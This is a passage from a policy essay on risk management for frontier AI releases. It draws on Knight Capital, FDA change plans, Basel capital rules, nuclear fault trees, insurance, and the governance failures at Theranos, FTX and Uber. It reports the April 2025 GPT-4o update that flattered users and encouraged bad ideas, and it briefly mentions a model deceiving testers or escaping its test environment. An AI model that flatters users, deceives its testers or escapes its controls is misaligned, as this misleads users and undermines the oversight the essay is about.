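Rare disasters barely show up in such data. If one model release in 500 caused a catastrophe, a developer with 25 releases a year would expect one catastrophe every 20 years. For most of that time, its record would look perfect whether or not its reviewers were good.

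Continuous delivery also relies on quick recovery. A company can tolerate a mistake that reaches 1% of its customers if the mistake shows up in minutes and an engineer can undo it by switching back. But withdrawing a model doesn't remove pathogen instructions from someone who has already obtained them, or weights from a thief who has copied them. For dangers like these, ordinary software practice is a decent guide to how to check, which is early, in small pieces, and with people who understand the work. But it gives no reason to think that a developer can leave the checking until after release.

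### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

One bad change can do enormous damage, even in ordinary software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time.

Knight was updating the system that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the part that counted completed trades without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep trading even after it had filled an order.

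Knight took the precaution of installing the new code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server started running Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, but this made those servers run Power Peg too.

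Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. An automatic cutoff would at least have limited the loss, but nothing stopped the trading when the account holding the unwanted shares exceeded its $2 million limit. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts.

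A change advisory board probably wouldn't have saved Knight. Its members might have asked why the old code was still there, but they would have been reviewing a plan to install new code on eight servers, and the mistake came later. Compliance reviews didn't help either. Knight's staff had assessed the firm's controls under a new market rule, mostly by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. They didn't ask what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Ten months before the disaster, a different error had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed little more than that error. After the disaster, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

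Knight's loss suggests that small releases and a quick rollback are not enough, because its rollout was gradual and the rollback made things worse. But the controls Knight lacked were a second check by a colleague, which would probably have taken less than an hour, and an automatic limit. Both are much closer to what DORA recommends than to committee review.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators have had to find a way to review AI products that keep changing. A company that sells AI software for reading X-rays normally needs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining the software can easily have such an effect, so the company has a good reason not to retrain it, even when doing so could improve it.

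The FDA addresses this with a pre-approved change plan, which sets out the changes a company may release without fresh approval and the tests that apply to them. The company submits the plan with the device. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for three parts: a description of each planned change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol has to set the pass mark in advance. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

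The FDA recommends that a company's plan include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If the company follows the plan, it can release the update without asking the agency again. It will probably need a new review if it departs significantly from the plan, and if it sells the altered device without one, the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

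The makers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, have updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The makers also compared the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one did no worse. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test.

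The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Changes that a company defines in its initial assessment don't trigger a new assessment, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how much detail the company must give. The provision covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, not general-purpose models as such.

Change plans only work for foreseeable changes. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome a European proposal to adopt them for medical devices, but note that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate what they will want to change. They add that experience in the US suggests a plan gives a company only as much flexibility as the regulator will accept.

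An AI developer could agree on such a plan with its own risk function or an outside auditor. Some model updates would fit the plan quite well, but others clearly wouldn't.

| Update | Could a plan cover it? | Test or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same model on cheaper hardware | Yes | Scores on safety tests stay within a set margin |
| Retraining a model that wrongly refuses harmless medical questions | Usually | Fewer wrong refusals, and no more help with dangerous requests |
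| Adding a new training signal, such as users' ratings | Doubtful | Behavior may change in ways that nobody has listed |
| Giving the model a web browser | No | The model gains new ways to cause harm |
| Releasing a new, larger model | No | Nobody knows its abilities until someone tests them |

The limit on intended use is the hardest part to copy. A program that diagnoses lung disease is used for one thing, so it's fairly easy to tell when a change goes beyond that use. People use a chatbot for almost anything, so a developer would have to base the limit on what the model can do, for example by excluding any update that raises its score on a set of hacking tests by more than two points.

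### How much time sorting can save

A developer might finish a new version every four weeks and send each one for an eight-week review. If it releases each version without waiting for the verdict, two newer versions will be out by the time the first verdict arrives, and few people will still be using the model that was reviewed. If it waits, it can still release every four weeks, provided it has enough reviewers to work on two versions at once, but every version will reach users eight weeks later than it otherwise would.

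Now suppose that 90% of changes pass automated checks in one day, and only the riskiest 10% get the full eight-week review. The average delay falls from 56 days to 6.5 days (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 56), a reduction of about 88%.

Bundling changes together would remove most of that saving. If a version contains ten changes, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of needing full review, only about 35% of versions will avoid the long wait, and the average delay rises to about 37 days. AI developers often can't release the changes separately, as engineers can with ordinary software, because a training run blends many changes into one set of weights.

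The scheme also depends on sorting the changes correctly, which the delay figures don't measure. If the sorting misses one in ten risky changes, the average delay falls slightly, to just under six days, and a manager who watched only the delay would conclude that the process had improved.

Engineers would soon learn to describe changes in ways that qualify for the one-day review. Garreau writes in *Risk Management On The Clock* that a rigorous risk assessment at a financial firm takes six to eight months while business decisions take days, and that product teams learn to bypass the risk staff. Garreau runs a company that sells faster risk software, so the numbers may be high, but it is easy to believe that teams behave this way.

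One remedy is to give a random 5% of the fast-tracked changes a full review after release. This adds no delay, and for every 100 changes it adds four or five reviews to the ten the developer was already doing. If a change poses a danger that the company can't undo, a review after release comes too late for that change and can only help the company sort later ones better.

### An update that passed its tests

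OpenAI had a sorting failure of this kind in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged some bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI wrote on May 2 that its staff had expected a fairly subtle update. They had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the automated tests and the user trial.

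Under the scheme with the 6.5-day average, this update would probably have gone out in a day. It would also have satisfied a pre-approved change plan that used the tests OpenAI was already running. A full review might well have caught the flattery, but reviewers would not have needed eight weeks to notice it. A reviewer with the power to block the release could probably have found the problem in an afternoon by asking the uneasy testers what was bothering them.

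The quick rollback limited the damage, as supporters of continuous delivery would expect. It helped that the fault was obvious to anyone who chatted with the model. If the update had made GPT-4o slightly more useful to someone designing a weapon, ordinary users would have had no reason to complain, and the model might have stayed in use for months.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and that problems such as deception and unreliability would be grounds for blocking a release even when test scores looked good. This adds human judgment to updates the company had been treating as routine. That seems right, because many of the British firms' incidents came from changes that weren't classed as major.

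### From months of testing to days

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for serious risks, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which was about to launch. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That month it also revised its safety framework to rely more on automated tests that could keep up with faster releases.

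The reply is partly right, because a computer can ask a model 10,000 questions in an afternoon. Other tests need people and time, such as finding a new way around a safeguard or checking whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory. If the GPT-4 testers needed two months to find a danger, presumably nobody had known to write an automated test for it. The GPT-4o update doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI blames a missing test and a poor decision more than a lack of time.

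According to the same report, people familiar with the process also worried that OpenAI had sometimes tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. The company said the versions were practically identical. It may be right, but such beliefs can be mistaken, as when Knight Capital thought all eight of its servers had the same code. Before a release, someone should confirm that the model is the one the testers examined, which takes very little time.

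Developers have faced even more pressure to test quickly in 2026 because they release models so often. The White House accord doesn't set a minimum testing period, and neither would Amodei's proposed waiting period, which doesn't apply to public releases. With each release, developers could at least publish how many days the testers had, which version they tested and which changes skipped the full review.

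## Whether risk can be managed without a loss history

AI developers have no loss history for the dangers that worry people most, so it matters how much of bank risk management would work without one.

Operational risk is the closest thing in banking to an AI developer's problem. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events." That includes a dishonest trader, a hacked server and a faulty model. The committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Each country decides how to write these standards into its own rules.

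### A loss that comes once in a thousand years

Under standards the committee agreed in 2004, a large bank could use its own model to work out how much capital it needed for operational risk. The bank had to estimate the total annual loss that it would exceed in only one year in a thousand, known as the 99.9% level. Analysts usually fitted one curve to the number of losses in a year and another to their size. They then simulated perhaps a million years by computer and took the total that only 1,000 of those years exceeded.

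No bank has a thousand years of records, so the answer depended heavily on guesses about losses larger than any the bank had seen. A bank might have ten losses a year above €1 million, with the number of losses above a given size falling to a quarter each time that size doubles. The loss it would exceed only once in a thousand years is then about €100 million. But ten years of records would contain only about 100 losses above €1 million, too few to be confident that the number falls to a quarter rather than a third or a fifth. The thousand-year loss is about €330 million if the number falls to a third and about €53 million if it falls to a fifth, so two competent analysts using the same records could disagree by a factor of six.

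In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abandoning these models, saying that they were complex and that banks' methods varied so much that people had lost confidence in the resulting capital figures. Banks also had a reason to prefer whichever respectable model gave the lowest figure. The committee removed the models from its standards in December 2017. The largest US banks are still subject to rules that use them, but according to the law firm Orrick (2026), a March 2026 proposal would end that.

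### How much a clean record is worth

The Basel Committee replaced the models with a formula, set out in its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*. The formula starts with the business indicator, which measures the size of a bank's business from items in its accounts such as interest and fees. The business indicator component (BIC) is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A bank with a business indicator of €35 billion has a BIC of €5.37 billion.

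The bank's own history comes in through the loss component, or LC, which is 15 times its average annual operational losses over the past ten years. The two combine in a multiplier:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The capital requirement is the BIC times the multiplier. For the €35 billion bank, it works out like this:

| Average annual losses | LC/BIC | Multiplier | Capital required |
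|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €2.9 billion |
| €358 million | 1 | 1.00 | €5.4 billion |
| €716 million | 2 | 1.24 | €6.7 billion |

A clean record therefore saves the bank a lot of money, but the capital charge still depends mostly on the size of the business. Even a bank that lost nothing in ten years must hold more than half of the capital its size implies.

The rules for banks with short records are more useful to an AI developer. A bank should have ten years of good-quality loss data, though it can use as few as five while it moves to the new system. With fewer than five, its capital charge is based on size alone, so a short clean record doesn't lower it. But the supervisor may count a short bad record against the bank if the losses seem representative. This asymmetry makes sense because a few serious losses are stronger evidence of a problem than a few quiet years are of safety.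 Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, so on this principle it would get no credit yet for having had no disasters.

A government could apply the size-based part of the formula to AI developers. At its recent rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. If that were its business indicator, the charge would be about $11 billion, ignoring the exchange rate, and Anthropic could cover it with the money it raised in November. However, the percentages were designed for banks, and nobody knows whether they would be close to right for AI. Capital also pays for damage after it happens. And the Basel formula, like the OCC's risk categories, counts only harm to the bank itself.

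US regulators proposed in March to drop the multiplier, so the charge for the largest banks would depend on the BIC alone, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A 2023 US proposal would have kept the multiplier but never let it fall below one. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top supervisor, told Congress on December 1 that the central bank should finalize the new rules this month, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*. Elsewhere, Australia leaves loss history out of the calculation, while Canada includes it, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*.

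Bank supervisors are willing to set a capital charge without looking at the individual bank's losses. They can do this partly because they know a great deal about other banks' losses. The US proposal lowers charges for activities that have historically had less operational risk, such as investment management, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) points out. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* says banks would also still need an independent operational risk function that collects loss data. AI developers have no comparable industry-wide record of losses, though they could start building one by pooling reports of incidents and near misses.

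### Twelve clean releases

A dozen releases without a catastrophe are statistically weak evidence of safety, though an AI developer might cite them as a track record.

If every release has the same chance *p* of a serious failure, the chance that *n* releases in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would give such a run a 5% chance. That limit is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 12 releases it gives 25% (the exact figure is 22%). By this standard, a developer with 12 clean releases can rule out only failure rates above roughly one in four. A developer with a failure rate of one in five would still have about a 7% chance of 12 clean releases.

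The developer would need 300 clean releases, or 12 years at 25 releases a year, to show by this method that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.2% would take 60 years.

Everyday failures are much easier to measure, because every conversation is a separate trial. If reviewers check 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures of a given kind, such as the model giving a dangerous drug dose, the true rate is probably below one in 10,000. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 such failures daily.

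The rule of three also assumes that the next release is like the earlier ones. That assumption may roughly hold for insurance claims or pump failures, but it usually fails for AI models, because developers release a new model when it can do more than the last. If the first 12 models were too weak to break into a power company's network, their clean record is no evidence about the risk from a thirteenth that can. Better safeguards could lower the risk, but the number of past releases can't be used to tell whether they outweigh the added capability.

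No one can be sure that the 12 releases were harmless, either. A thief may have copied a model's weights undetected, or someone may have used a model to plan an attack that hasn't happened yet.

### Bank regulators leave out generative AI

Banks use models to approve loans and spot fraud, and US regulators issued guidance in 2011 on how to check them. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice. A bank should normally validate a model before using it, and let independent experts with enough influence to force changes challenge it. It should also compare the model's predictions with what happened. If a credit model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 6% do, the bank needs to fix or replace the model.

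The agencies left generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI out of the guidance because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In a footnote, they add that banks' own governance should determine the controls in the meantime.

A method that depends on comparing predictions with outcomes is hard to apply to a system that may change several times before the outcomes arrive. However, the bank regulators' guidance does not quite amount to an admission that their methods don't work on modern AI. It concerns banks that use AI, not the companies that build it, and it isn't binding even for the models it covers.

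Few people were satisfied with the exclusion for long. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agreed that the old framework didn't fit large language models but objected to removing it without a replacement. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argued that banks still had to face the risks. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners could use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The same month, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies,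 according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners. OCC (2026) suggests classifying a bank's AI systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them, and how closely people monitor them, more than by their technical sophistication. A crude program that can send payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Where failure would do more harm, the bank might restrict what the system can do alone, validate it more independently, or prepare better for its failure. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the OCC expects to keep revising it.

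An examiner can apply most of this without knowing how often the system fails. An AI developer could do the same, for instance by never letting a new model control its own test environment, however unlikely an escape seems. But if a developer can afford only one of two safeguards against equally terrible outcomes, it needs at least a rough idea of which outcome is more likely.

### How nuclear engineers estimated accidents

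Nuclear engineers needed a way to estimate accident risk in the early 1970s, when the United States was building dozens of large reactors and had no record of major accidents at them. The Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead the work, and his team's *Reactor Safety Study* came out in October 1975.

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what could happen next, branching each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from one of those failures, such as no emergency water reaching the reactor, to every combination of stuck valves, failed pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that nuclear risk analysts still combine the two.

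In a simple case, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the plant has two emergency pumps that each fail to start one time in 100. An accident happens if the pipe breaks and neither pump starts. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, so the accident will happen about once in 10 million years. Engineers can calculate that rate without having seen the accident because they have observed how often many such pumps fail.

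But suppose that one in ten pump failures comes from a loss of electricity, which stops both pumps. Then both fail about one time in 1,000, and the accident is roughly ten times more likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it's easy to miss. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many safety systems at once.

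The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the study was far too confident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group considered the method sound and a real advance, but said the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

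The accident at Three Mile Island two months later helped the method's reputation more than it hurt it. Regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a stuck valve while operators misread the situation and made it worse.

The headline number has held up less well. By 2011, five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had suffered severe core damage in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or roughly one per 2,900. This isn't a fair test, because Rasmussen's team analyzed two American plants, the Chernobyl design was very different, and three of the five reactors failed together when one tsunami knocked out their power. But the record suggests that a fault tree is better at showing which weaknesses matter most than at estimating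 the total risk.

Fault trees replaced one loss history with many smaller ones. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves from other industries. Nobody has comparable rates for an AI model deceiving its testers, or for a safeguard failing against a clever, unfamiliar attacker.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

Several groups have tried to build such models for AI anyway. Ziosi and colleagues, 29 researchers led from Oxford, describe one that adapts aerospace and nuclear methods and another that estimates how much easier AI makes each difficult step for an attacker. Malcolm Murray, the risk researcher who wants developers to borrow from other industries, is also one of the 29, and he and his colleagues developed a third. They choose a few representative scenarios, break each into steps, and estimate how often each step succeeds without AI. They then use benchmark scores and other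 evidence to judge how much AI helps, and combine the results. Researchers have applied the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack.

Ransomware attacks on small businesses are a good example because people can count some of the steps. The numbers here are invented. Without AI, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $250,000, for a total of $50 million. Experts think a new model would double the attempts and raise the success rate to 3%. The total would then be $150 million, so the model would add $100 million of harm a year.

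The experts think the number of attempts might stay the same or as much as quadruple, and the success rate might be anywhere from 2% to 4.5%. The model adds nothing if both are at the low end and $400 million if both are at the high end. When a computer draws thousands of random combinations from these ranges, treating the two guesses as unrelated, about nine in ten results fall between $17 million and $285 million. But if the experts have misjudged how capable the model is, both guesses will be wrong in the same direction, and the true range is wider.

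For a catastrophe, nearly every number has to come from judgment. In a survey published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. That increase amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, which can help in deciding how much to spend on prevention. The experts also thought that two safeguards, screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting the models better, could reverse most of the increase in risk.

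These numbers may be unreliable, because most of the experts expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, and a model had done it by April 2025. People who were wrong by five years about something measurable may be at least as wrong about the chance of an epidemic, which nobody can check. Their view that the risk would rise several-fold, and that safeguards would help, is probably safer to rely on than the 1.5% figure.

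Ziosi and colleagues identify similar problems in estimating the likelihood and the severity of a risk. There are no relevant past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of losing control over an AI system. Asking experts may be necessary, but researchers have hardly studied how well it works for frontier AI. Severity is difficult to estimate because money lost to hackers, deaths from a pathogen and damage to people's rights don't fit on one scale. A single score can hide these problems and look more precise than it is. The paper leaves them open and proposes no solutions.

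Most developers base their safety frameworks on capability thresholds rather than estimates of risk. This is sensible when loss data is missing, because developers can test for an ability before anyone has misused it. But Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave no margin for the possibility that tests underestimate a model's capabilities. They also point out that in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides how often a catastrophic accident is acceptable. Capability thresholds may appeal to developers partly because they can use them without saying how much risk they are accepting.

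### What insurers will cover

Insurers have to decide whether they can price AI risk without a loss history, and many have preferred not to price it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

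Insurers mainly fear many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that caused 10,000 losses at the same time. Ordinary insurance works because losses such as house fires mostly happen separately. Thousands of businesses that use the same AI model share its faults, so one fault could cause losses at many of them together.

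Insurers are more willing to cover risks they can measure and limit. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering chatbot errors through the start-up Armilla, which first assesses the model. The policy pays out if the model later performs worse than it did in the assessment. This needs little loss history because the assessment provides a baseline and the policy limit caps the insurer's loss, though neither helps much with a risk such as a pathogen.

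The largest AI developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million in coverage for AI risks by October 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims. Doing so would be a voluntary version of a bank's capital charge.

Nuclear power also began without a loss history. In 1957 a government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but it didn't quantify how likely such an accident was. Private insurers together offered only $60 million of cover per plant. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million more from the government and capped the industry's liability at the combined amount. Reactor owners got this protection only because they also needed a federal license to operate. If AI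 developers ever asked for a similar guarantee, the government would have a strong argument for demanding similar control.

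## Theranos, FTX and Uber as tests of growth without controls

AI developers have little loss history, but they can study other young companies that grew faster than their controls. Theranos, FTX and Uber were each valued at billions of dollars while they lacked basic checks, and courts and investigators later documented the failures in unusual detail. The cases are most useful for seeing which control each company lacked, who could have supplied it, and whether a bank's structure would have prevented the harm.

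### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion, but its device never worked reliably. The SEC alleged in 2018 that Theranos used the device for only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it sold, and ran the rest on other companies' machines. Kingshuk Das, who later directed the company's laboratory, testified that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use," according to Courthouse News.

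Theranos's board was famous but knew little about laboratories. It included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, along with former senators and retired military commanders. A couple of directors had medical training, but none specialized in blood testing. The directors also had almost no power. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, Holmes's shares carried more than 99% of the votes from late 2013.

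US law gave Theranos one independent check. A clinical laboratory must have a qualified director responsible for the quality of its results, a role somewhat like a bank's risk chief. Adam Rosendorff, who held the job until late 2014, testified that he had repeatedly raised doubts about the tests. Theranos replaced him with a dermatologist who had treated Holmes's deputy, Ramesh Balwani. The dermatologist testified to working five to ten hours in total. A large bank's board must approve both the removal and the appointment of a risk chief. A similar rule at Theranos might have led someone to question the choice of a dermatologist.

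But access to the board didn't help much at Theranos. Tyler Shultz, a junior employee, took his doubts to his grandfather George, a director, who sided with Holmes. Walgreens, the company's biggest retail partner, hired a laboratory consultant, who asked to see the laboratory and suggested comparing Theranos's results for 50 patients with Stanford Hospital's. Carreyrou writes that Holmes refused both requests and that Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because it feared losing the deal to a rival. Walgreens was about to sell the tests in its stores and was entitled to insist on the comparison, which would have cost little.

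Theranos evaded inspectors once before they exposed the problem. In 2013, according to Carreyrou, managers kept a state inspector away from the room that held the company's own devices. In 2015 a former employee, Erika Cheung, complained to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates US laboratories, and its inspectors examined the company more closely. Fortune (2016) reported that they found 81 patients had received blood results without adequate quality control over six months.

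CMS warned Theranos in January 2016 that patients were in immediate jeopardy. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter from that March, rejected the company's plan to fix the problems. Inspectors checked the plan's references and found that some of the exhibits it cited weren't in the binder. Theranos had also concluded that "No patient impact is expected" without explaining how it knew, and had promised quarterly audits without writing a procedure for them. A board member who only skimmed the binder might have found it reassuring.

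Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022. In *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), a federal appeals court upheld both convictions and an order to repay $452 million. A full set of bank-style committees would probably have changed little, because Holmes could have chosen their members as she chose the laboratory director. The check that worked was an inspector who had a legal right to enter and acted on a former employee's tip.

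### FTX

FTX.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened in May 2019 and went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of the trading firm Alameda Research. In November 2023 a jury found him guilty of diverting billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda, according to ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management*.

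John J. Ray III, the bankruptcy specialist who took over FTX, had dealt with the collapse of Enron and had seen nothing as bad as FTX. In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022) told the court that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. The group had no accounting department of its own and no accurate list of its bank accounts. Staff requested money in an online chat, and supervisors approved payments with personalized emojis. Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that deleted messages automatically, and encouraged employees to do the same, so few records of decisions survived. Fortune (2023) reported that a later review by the new managers found a "pervasive lack of records."

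Some of this was ordinary carelessness, but it made the theft much easier to hide. FTX.com automatically closed the positions of customers whose losses grew too large, but it had secretly exempted Alameda from parts of that rule. Ray (2022) told Congress in *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* that Alameda could borrow customers' funds without any effective limit. He added that FTX lacked the finance and risk staff that almost any company near its size would have.

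The most important missing control was segregation of funds, which means keeping customers' money apart from the company's own. An outside custodian could have held the deposits, and an accountant could have compared them every day with what FTX owed customers. A gap of about $8 billion, the prosecutors' figure for the missing customer money, would have been hard to overlook. Two accounting firms approved parts of FTX's 2021 accounts. Ray noted that one firm advertised a headquarters in the metaverse, and he advised the court not to rely on the accounts.

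FTX also had lawyers and compliance staff, and several employees complained about serious problems. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), a review for the bankruptcy court, describes settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers. A lawyer at Alameda who raised concerns about its handling of customer funds lost the job within three months and received $2 million. An executive who wrote to Bankman-Fried about investors being misled was advised to apologize to him, and later received a settlement worth more than $16 million. Investigators working for FTX's new managers concluded that the company's lawyers had not properly investigated the complaints.

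The lawyer who handled most of these settlements was chief compliance officer of FTX's American exchange, and had also joined the group as Alameda's general counsel. In a bank's terms, he was in both the first and second lines. The new managers sued him over his conduct, and the case was still pending when Cleary reported.

LedgerX, an FTX business that traded futures and options under federal licenses, fared much better. Bankman-Fried and his co-founder did not control its digital assets as they did those of the main businesses, and Ray believed it was solvent. It held about $303 million of the $564 million in cash that he initially located. Its regulator probably deserves some credit, but FTX had bought LedgerX only a year earlier, and LedgerX may have kept its previous owners' practices.

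A risk chief at FTX would have been one more person for Bankman-Fried to deceive or pay off. An outside custodian and a regulator would have had a better chance of stopping him, because neither would have depended on him for a job.

### Why investors accept weak boards

Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into each of these companies without insisting on a board that could control the founder. Elizabeth Pollman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests an explanation in *Startup Governance* (2019): a startup's founders, investors and employees want different things, and the same people often play several roles. For example, an investor with a board seat is supposed to supervise the founder, but also has to sell the next round of shares at a higher price and persuade other founders to accept money from the same fund.

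Venture capital funds also make most of their profit from a few big winners. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 30 companies and one of those stakes grows to $600 million. Close supervision that prevents a scandal at one of the others saves the fund at most $10 million. If a reputation for interfering drives away the winner's founder, the fund misses out on a $590 million profit. Each investor is behaving sensibly, but the calculation omits possible harm to people outside the company.

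Large numbers of small investors make the problem worse. About 600 outsiders together owned a quarter of FTX.com's parent company, and Ray knew of none with more than 2% of any part of the group. An investor with 1% would have paid the whole cost of a careful check and received 1% of the benefit. Private companies also lack the short sellers and public filings that sometimes expose trouble at listed ones. Their employees often own shares they can't easily sell, so speaking up could cost them a lot.

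Pollman's argument applies fairly well to AI developers, which investors have also competed to fund. It applies less well to Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, and hardly at all to Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. Even a board with the formal power to remove the founder may struggle to use it, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

### The breach Uber hid

In late 2016 hackers copied data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers. They had found a key to Uber's cloud storage in its engineers' code. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report bugs. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach, and Sullivan had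 testified to the agency about ten days before he learned of the new one.

Uber told the public a year later, after a new chief executive arrived. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony.

Sullivan, the executive responsible for preventing breaches, was also deciding who would hear about one. At a bank, someone outside the security team would have run a procedure for grading the incident and reporting it to the regulator. Sullivan did tell the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but that did not lead Uber to disclose the breach. It came out after Uber's board asked an outside law firm to examine the security team, which suggests that directors can uncover a secret when they send their own investigators.

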